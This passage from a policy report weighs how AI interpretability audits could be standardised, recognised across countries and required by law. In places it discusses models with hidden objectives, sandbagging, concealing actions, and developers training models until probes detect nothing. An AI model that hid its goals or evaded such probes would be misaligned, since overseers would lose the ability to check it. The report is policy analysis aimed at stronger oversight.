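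Appia's design also includes "evidence pass-through", which lets a company that builds on a model reuse the model developer's evidence instead of repeating the assessment. This works well for facts that don't change, such as who approved the training data, but it is riskier for interpretability evidence. If a bank retrains a model on its own documents, the developer's probe may no longer work on the retrained version. A specification would need to state how much retraining makes the developer's evidence invalid.

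### Who should write the tests

If developers write the standard, they will be writing tests that their own products must pass. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, worries that in interpretability, the people with the deepest access to a model also have the strongest reason to show that it can be understood and trusted. Moller does not accuse companies of inventing results; the concern is that this incentive influences the questions they ask and the findings they emphasise.

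Developers of closed models can give outsiders access, which answers part of the usual objection that only developers have the models and the people who know how to examine them. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had started work. In September, he had conceded that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats that control as the central weakness of self-reporting.

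The claim about expertise is weaker. Much of the work that revealed flaws in interpretability methods came from universities, LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also published disappointing results for methods their own companies had worked on. But a negative result about a method harms a company much less than a negative result about a product it sells, so this record does not show that developers would choose hard tests for themselves.

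Appia's supporters instead want to bring rivals together under a neutral host. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*, on the technology site Techstrong, emphasises neutrality between vendors. This neutrality makes it harder for OpenAI to write a rule that only OpenAI can meet, but it does less to stop several developers from agreeing on an easy test that suits them all. The other members might object, and an insurer such as Armilla AI has a financial reason to want tests that predict losses. Certifiers have mixed incentives, because they need credible tests but also need companies to buy them.

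A sensible division of work would have developers write the parts that depend on their systems, such as how to request activations and what a test costs to run, while people who do not sell models choose the test prompts, controls and pass marks. Appia's members currently write the specifications in working groups instead, and it plans to bring in academics, governments and civil society through an advisory board. Most of the researchers who know how interpretability methods fail would therefore advise on the tests rather than draft them, unless they joined as members.

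## Could countries agree on a standard and accept each other's results?

Countries could probably agree fairly soon on vocabulary and on how to report interpretability results. Accepting a foreign auditor's verdict on a secret model would be much harder, because they would have to trust work they might not be allowed to see.

### Who writes international standards

The main international body for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts about how such bodies handle advanced AI. They report that SC 42 has 45 countries as full members and 25 as observers. A national standards body represents each country.

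Each full member has one vote. Under the ISO and IEC rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the full members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If all 45 full members voted and no observers did, it would take 12 votes against a draft to block it, so no single country has a veto. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one vote.

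An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If a country proposed an interpretability standard in January 2027, it would appear between mid-2028 and early 2030. A committee that started in mid-2025 would have done so before researchers published activation oracles. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start a revision at any time.

One faster route is for an outside organisation to write a specification and submit it to ISO/IEC for approval. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Appia Foundation, has done this with a format for listing the components of a piece of software. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get rules that suit them.

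The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are made up of national bodies from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom. Since 2022, however, EU law has allowed only bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area to make decisions on standards requested by the Commission. British experts could help draft a standard for the AI Act, but Britain could not vote on it, even though its AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced evaluators in the world.

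National institutes such as the UK's and the US CAISI can publish technical guidance without an international vote, so they can move much faster, but their guidance does not bind anyone abroad. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of such institutes from ten countries (counting the EU as one), whose work includes common testing practices. China is not a member. Roberts and Ziosi found that links between the institutes and ISO/IEC seemed weak, although two other groups that write AI guidance, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, have formal liaisons with SC 42.

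### Which countries should write which standard

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards. It rates each group on three criteria. Responsiveness is how quickly the group can write and revise a standard. Legitimacy depends on whether a broad range of countries and other interested parties take part and accept the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write rules that people can apply and check.

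| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US-aligned countries, including the US itself, and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

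The group in the last row looks like a poor choice to standardise interpretability methods, because it has low responsiveness and low expertise, while the methods change quickly and few people know how they fail. The brief argues for broad participation on the grounds that interface standards have to let systems work together across borders. That argument fits shared software better than tests of a model, and the brief does not make a separate case for interpretability.

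A better argument for including every country is that a method reveals little about any particular model. Researchers have already published instructions for training a linear probe, for example. Test prompts and detailed findings about a model's safeguards are more sensitive. A global committee could therefore write the method while a few trusted institutes held the prompts and detailed findings.

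Publishing a method still carries some risk, because a developer that knew exactly how foreign auditors would probe its model could train the model until the probe detected nothing. The standard could reduce this risk by specifying the procedure publicly but letting auditors privately choose which layers to probe and which texts to train the probe on.

The three groups could also work in sequence. The brief suggests the like-minded countries could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42. For interpretability, this seems better than starting in SC 42, because the institutes could find out which tests work before 45 countries voted on them.

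### What happened with fairness standards

Roberts and Ziosi examined standards for fairness in language models because researchers and policymakers had worked on fairness for years. Even so, their interviewees described four problems.

One was adoption. Railways need a common gauge, so they have a commercial reason to agree on one. A standard that limits harm to other people usually needs pressure from a law, a customer or a certification scheme. Interviewees said that most international AI standards had low take-up, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI.

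Countries also disagree about what is fair. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio is exactly 80%, so the process meets the rule. One interviewee said using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

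Participation was uneven. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that big technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while people from civil society struggle to find five. Some AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent. Efforts to bring in more people also slowed the work, because new members reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

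The fourth problem was that the existing standards were out of date. Many were written for systems that sort people or things into categories, where a tester can count how often each group gets a good outcome. A language model writes text, which is much harder to score in this way.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts largely agree, and leave "leading-edge" technical details to faster organisations. For interpretability, SC 42 could require auditors to record the model version, the controls and any failed tests. The national institutes could write a separate document on how to train and test a probe, and revise it every few months.

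This is one case study, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents all AI standards. Speed would probably be a bigger problem for interpretability, which is less mature. Disagreement about values might be milder, at least for measurement. An AUROC of 0.95 means the same thing in China as in the EU, although regulators could still disagree about whether 0.95 is good enough.

### Different aims, secrets and a shortage of evaluators

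Countries may want to use the same method for different purposes. A probe that recognises requests for help with biological weapons works the same way as one that recognises political speech a government has banned. China's rules for public AI services cover political content as well as safety. Democracies might not want to support a standard that could help with censorship, even if the method is already public. They could limit the standard to how auditors measure a probe's accuracy, without endorsing any choice of what it detects.

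National security creates a different difficulty, because governments test whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the detailed results could help an attacker. Suppose the United States told Japan that a model had passed an internal test for sandbagging but withheld the prompts, the layers and the failed attempts. Japan could not tell whether the auditors had used good controls or whether the probe had learned to detect an odd writing habit instead of sandbagging. Close allies can share some classified results, but a worldwide arrangement cannot depend on such sharing.

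Few countries could run the tests themselves. The outside evaluators that have published work on frontier models are mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, with a smaller group in Singapore. Countries without such teams would gain the most from accepting foreign results, because they would otherwise have none. But they would depend on evaluators from the countries that benefit most from the developers' success, and they would have little influence over the test. Roberts and Ziosi were told that members from poorer countries send smaller delegations to standards meetings and often abstain. They recommend small, continuing grants to help academics and experts from those countries take part.

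### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House's own version, in which the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list still calls it AI. Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

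The talks came closest to interpretability on 10 November, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed the coming summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could include methods for examining a model's internals, but Bessent was describing an expectation rather than an agreement.

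Xi and Trump met on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment, and does not mention testing or standards. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also said he and Xi agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that no details followed.

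Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Interpretability could do little to verify such a promise, because the promise concerns who gives an order, which an inspector could not learn from a model's activations.

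The two governments have therefore announced no agreement to share testing methods, exchange results or inspect each other's models. Relations also worsened in some respects. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither country is likely to give the other's experts access to secret weights under these conditions.

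American companies would also give up more secrecy than Chinese companies if the two countries agreed to inspect each other's strongest models. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so American researchers can already examine them without permission. Chinese researchers can do the same with Llama and Gemma, but not with Claude or OpenAI's leading models.

The incident channel looks like a more realistic place to start, and it matches the 2024 brief's suggestion that the United States and China work on plans for responding to incidents. To use it well, the two governments would need common terms for what a model did and how investigators know. For example, investigators who concluded that a model had concealed its actions could report whether their evidence came from its outputs, its written reasoning or its activations. The governments could exchange that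 information without revealing the activations.

### How mutual recognition works

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's test results or certificates instead of repeating the work. Faveri and colleagues count the lack of such agreements as a gap in AI governance, because without them companies face several certification schemes that may be incompatible. Countries can recognise each other's results without having the same laws. Japan could accept a British measurement that a detector caught 64% of dangerous requests and still decide that 64% was too low.

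The closest precedent is the Common Criteria, a standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart-card chips. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first recognition arrangement in 1998, and about 30 countries now take part. A typical certification has four steps:

1. The manufacturer writes down what security the product provides and which version it wants certified.
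2. A licensed laboratory tests that version.
3. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

Members also inspect each other's certification bodies from time to time. Some countries issue certificates, while others only accept them. An interpretability arrangement could work the same way, which would let a country with no skilled evaluators take part.

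The precedent is less encouraging for deep inspection. The Common Criteria have seven levels of scrutiny, and members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since 2014, they have generally had to accept certificates only up to level 2, which does not require evaluators to examine the product's source code. Higher levels are recognised only if experts from several countries have already agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. Members changed the rule to make results easier to compare and reproduce. By analogy, countries would be unlikely to accept a general certificate that somebody had inspected a model's internals, but they might accept the result of a detailed test for one narrow claim.

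The arrangement also lets a member refuse a certificate for a product that would protect classified information. Governments would probably want a similar exception for AI models used for military or intelligence work, where a hidden fault could do some of the most damage.

A shared standard does not guarantee that countries will accept each other's results either. China has adopted the ISO/IEC version of the Common Criteria as a national standard, but it is not part of the recognition arrangement. The same could easily happen with interpretability. Chinese and American auditors might follow identical instructions for training a probe, and each government might still reject the other country's results.

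Certified products can also have serious flaws. In 2017, researchers discovered that widely used security chips from Infineon could generate weak encryption keys, although the chips had passed a Common Criteria evaluation at a high assurance level. Estonia had to block the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards until their owners updated them. Recognition spreads a mistake like this because countries that accept a certificate do not repeat the tests that might have revealed the flaw.

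### What countries could recognise first

Countries could start with the parts that require the least trust in one another:

| Part of the standard | What another country has to trust | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and report format | Almost nothing | Possible now |
| Tests on open-weight models | Very little, because anyone can repeat them | Possible now, and useful for comparing laboratories |
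| A detector's error rates on a closed model | The laboratory, the test prompts and the developer's account of which model is running | Possible among close allies after trials |
| A verdict that a model has no hidden objective | All of that, and the method itself | Not yet, because no method is reliable enough |

Other industries offer some support for this order. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends establishing definitions and measurement standards early, one of its lessons from case studies that include nanotechnology, telecommunications and the internet.

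Tests on open-weight models would show whether laboratories in different countries get the same results. Food and medical laboratories already check their agreement by measuring identical samples and comparing results. An organiser could send each interpretability laboratory the same 20 versions of an open model, ten of them with a planted objective, without saying which ten. Each laboratory would also train a probe following the same instructions and report its AUROC. If the true AUROC were 0.95 and each laboratory tested its probe on its own 500 positive and 500 negative cases, two results would usually differ by no more than about 0.02 by chance. A gap of 0.10 would mean that the instructions were too loose, that the laboratories had used different kinds of text, or that one of them had made a mistake.

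American and Chinese laboratories could both take part without sharing secrets, since they would all use public weights. The network of national institutes could organise a first round among its members and publish the instructions so that laboratories elsewhere could repeat it. A good result would not prove that a laboratory could audit a frontier model, but it would give other countries a reason to take that laboratory's measurements seriously.

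## Should interpretability checks be required by law now?

Governments have five main choices, which they can combine.

| Choice | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Fund research only | Nothing |
| Require disclosure | Publish how it uses interpretability, if at all |
| Run voluntary pilots | Nothing, unless it volunteers for an outside test |
| Require internal evidence for certain claims | Support a claim such as "no hidden objective" with evidence from the model's internals, using a method it chooses |
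| Prescribe a method | Run a named test and reach a set score |

The first three look justified now, but the last two do not yet, mainly because nobody knows how often the tools miss faults that arose by accident.

### Fund research only

The most detailed case for public funding is the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic research priority and support it with grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools. It also proposes that federal agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to search for weaknesses in models meant for high-stakes uses and try to fix them. The White House's AI Action Plan likewise treats interpretability as a research priority.

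The best argument for this choice is that the tools are still unreliable, which research can fix but a mandate cannot. Companies may also neglect work that brings no quick commercial return. The main drawback is that no developer has to use the results or disclose what it finds.

The memo's third proposal would put some pressure on developers by having federal buyers favor systems that people understand better. Buyers would count poor understanding as part of a system's price. For example, if one company offered a system for $10 million and another offered a better-understood one for $11 million, an agency that valued the first system's extra risk at $2 million would buy the second. The agency would need a way to rank systems by how well people understand them. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that this is currently difficult and calls standard metrics "potentially premature".

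### Require disclosure

In April 2025, Amodei thought it made no sense to mandate interpretability tests yet, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He favoured requiring developers to publish their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 later that year, it argued that without a legal duty, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

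Disclosure takes little effort and is possible whether or not interpretability methods work. Its main weakness is that a developer can comply by reporting that it ran no interpretability tests, or by making a weak test sound impressive. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that disclosure alone would let the government rank companies' efforts. It would help to require answers to specific questions, such as which version of the model the developer examined, how many planted faults its tools missed, and whether the results affected the decision to release. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already require safety documents, so lawmakers would only have to add to them.

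### What Amodei has changed his mind about

Amodei now supports much stronger regulation, but he has not called for an interpretability mandate. Lockwood quotes his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wrote that "the only solution is legislation" if companies are to keep working on the risks of autonomous AI. At that point he was still asking for transparency laws, according to the UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*.

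By June, Amodei wanted to "go beyond transparency", as he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The essay does not mention interpretability.

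The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay does not require interpretability checks either. Evaluators would receive the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to their questions, but the framework does not specify whether they would see activations. One of its enforcement options treats insufficient time or access as a violation, so an evaluator who needed evidence from inside the model to judge the risk of losing control might have grounds to demand it.

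Amodei changed his mind about testing because the dangers had become concrete, and his main example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. This change is consistent with his 2025 objection to interpretability mandates, which was about the reliability of the tools, because more dangerous models do not make the tools more reliable.

### Run voluntary pilots

Seth and Sankarapu made their proposed audits voluntary because they accept that the methods are immature. They hope that by 2028 a developer could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit, run in a secure enclave, when it reports to EU regulators under Article 55. Sengupta and colleagues would start with medium-sized open models.

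A voluntary pilot can show whether outsiders get the same results as the developer before anyone's right to sell a product depends on the answer. The main drawback is that developers with something to hide can refuse to take part, so a series of good results might show only that careful companies volunteer.

Seth and Sankarapu also propose a legal change that governments could make immediately and that requires no new tests. Legislation would state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, so that a company could not present outputs that show no problems as proof that its model has no hidden objective.

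### Require internal evidence for certain claims

Under this option, a developer claiming that its model had no hidden objective would have to submit evidence from the model's internals, while one claiming only that its model was unbiased within stated limits could rely on output tests. Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to set different standards of proof for these two kinds of claim, but they do not call for a mandate in the near term. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that mandates, together with outside audits and public benchmarks, could overcome companies' reluctance to open their models to inspection.

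The strongest argument for the rule is that output tests cannot settle such claims, so a regulator who accepts the claims on that basis may have very little evidence for them. The main drawback is that the evidence the rule requires may also be poor. Developers could also avoid the rule by dropping the claim. That would at least be honest, but the regulator would still not know whether the model was safe.

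The consequences that a law attaches to a bad result matter as much as the test. Suppose 10 out of 200 models have hidden objectives, and a detector flags nine of those and 19 of the 190 sound models. A law that blocked every flagged model would stop 19 sound models to stop nine bad ones. A law that required further investigation could use the same detector with much less harm from false alarms. Developers disagree about blocking. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic wants the government to be able to.

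### Prescribe a method

None of the main proposals would write a particular interpretability method into law. The best argument for doing so is that if every developer ran the same test, none could pick the easiest one, and a regulator could compare the scores. The main drawback is that the law might require a test that does not work.

A prescribed method would also favour companies that already use it. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). That accusation would be harder to answer if the rules required interpretability, in which Anthropic has invested heavily.

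### Build models to be inspectable

Sengupta and colleagues argue that developers should design models for inspection instead of trying to explain them afterwards. Such a model would have separable parts, fewer connections between them, and "audit hooks" that keep a permanent record of which parts produced each decision. An auditor could then trace a decision without first working out how the whole model is organised.

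The paper is inconsistent about whether these constraints make models less capable. It accepts in one place that they reduce a model's raw capacity, but suggests in another that models might become more transparent without losing capability. OpenAI's sparse models needed so much extra computing power that a law requiring sparsity now would in effect ban frontier models.

Keeping models open to later inspection would cost much less than requiring interpretability checks now. A law could require developers to keep the exact weights of every released model and of its version before safety training, along with the transcripts of serious incidents. It could also require a working way to read the models' activations. Investigators could then use better tools on today's models as those tools become available, for example after an accident. This seems to be the most useful binding rule available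 now, because it would be worthwhile whichever interpretability method eventually succeeds.

### A rule could freeze a young field

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) objects that AI bills treat the technology as static, so their definitions may not fit future models. Amodei reports a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. He writes that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. It is much harder for a legislature to amend a law than for a company to amend its own policy.

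A law written in 2024 might well have required sparse autoencoders, then the leading interpretability method. In March 2025, Google DeepMind published disappointing results with them.

The usual reply is to put the duty in the law and the technical details in guidance that an agency can revise. Anthropic proposes this kind of rulemaking, with limits on the agency's discretion. Lan and colleagues add that delay is also risky, because the research may become too large and varied to organise later. These replies work well for disclosure and reasonably well for a rule that lets developers choose their method, but they do not justify a law that names a specific method.

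### Developers could optimise for the test

If a product must pass a test before a company can sell it, the company has a reason to make it pass whether or not it is safe. Seth and Sankarapu would have any future standard combine several kinds of evidence and make resistance to gaming a central requirement.

Developers can also train models to pass behavioural tests, so this problem is not a reason to prefer those tests. But internal evidence is valuable mainly as an independent check on behaviour, and training models to pass the check would make it less independent. The pressure to do so would be greatest under a prescribed method with a published pass mark, and weaker in a pilot, where failing has less serious consequences for the company.

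### A pass could give false assurance

The detector in the earlier example passed 172 of the 200 models, and only one of them had a hidden objective, so a buyer would reasonably find a pass reassuring. A pass would be less reassuring if the detector found nine out of ten planted objectives but only three out of ten that arose by accident. If the hidden objectives in these models were accidental, it would pass 178 models, including seven with hidden objectives. The chance that a passing model had a hidden objective would be about 4%, barely lower than the 5% chance before the test.

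A regulator could require every certificate to state the error rates and the kinds of fault used to measure them. Anthropic proposes that complying with a federal safety law should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law, which would give companies a reason to keep their other precautions after they pass. These measures reduce the danger, but many buyers will still read "passed" as "safe", which is the strongest objection to requiring internal evidence now.

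### Published tools could help people remove safeguards

Research that explains how a safeguard works can also help someone disable it. Seth and Sankarapu leave this problem open, while Anthropic would require evaluators to guard their privileged access as carefully as its sensitivity demands.

This objection applies more to careless publication than to a legal requirement. Researchers already publish such work voluntarily. A mandatory audit could keep the sensitive details confidential, although fewer people could then check the auditor's work.

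### The cost of waiting

In April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, there will be several years when nobody can reliably inspect very powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments would then have to choose between deploying systems they do not understand and slowing down while rivals move ahead.

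Laws also take time to come into force. The EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models two years after it published the AI Act. On the same schedule, a law passed in mid-2027 would take effect in mid-2029, so lawmakers have to judge how well interpretability methods will work by then. Amodei notes that in four years, models went from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

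Waiting could also entrench the current output tests. Seth and Sankarapu argue that speed, national competition and convenience all favour these tests, and that once lawmakers accept them as sufficient in one law, others are likely to copy it. They present this as an expectation rather than a proven result.

Requiring checks now also carries risks. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China. A 72-hour audit would cause little delay if enough auditors were available, but very few people could do the work now.

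Rapid improvement in models does not make an unreliable test useful. Delaying research, disclosure or pilots is harder to justify than delaying a testing requirement, because they produce the information that any stronger rule would need.

### When to move to a stronger rule

| Next step | Evidence that would justify it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure | Some developers use interpretability when they assess or monitor their models | Met |
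| Run pilots on closed models | Outsiders can run at least one method without taking the weights | Probably met for linear probes |
| Require internal evidence for certain claims | Separate teams reach the same verdicts, and their tools find faults that good behavioural tests miss | Not met |
| Prescribe a method | One method beats its rivals on several companies' models, over several generations, even when developers have a reason to game it | Far from met |

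For the third step, the test models should include faults produced by several training methods, as well as some that arose by accident. The sample need not be large. If a detector found every one of 29 independently created hidden objectives, a regulator could be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of objectives of that kind. There would also need to be enough qualified auditors to examine every developer the rule covered.

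The fate of state AI bills also suggests running pilots before requiring checks by law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Few companies now submit internal evidence to outsiders. If pilots made that normal, a later requirement would have a better chance of passing.

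The evidence could also justify scaling back the requirements. Seth and Sankarapu would reconsider their proposal if behavioural tests proved sufficient, if internal evidence did no better, or if oversight bodies came to accept ordinary records of a developer's safety process as enough. They say any two of these would mean their proposal was misdirected. If the pilots could not produce reproducible results, Seth and Sankarapu would want governments to narrow the claims that developers must prove. A regulator might then ask whether the restrictions around a model would hold if it had a hidden objective, instead of asking whether it has one.
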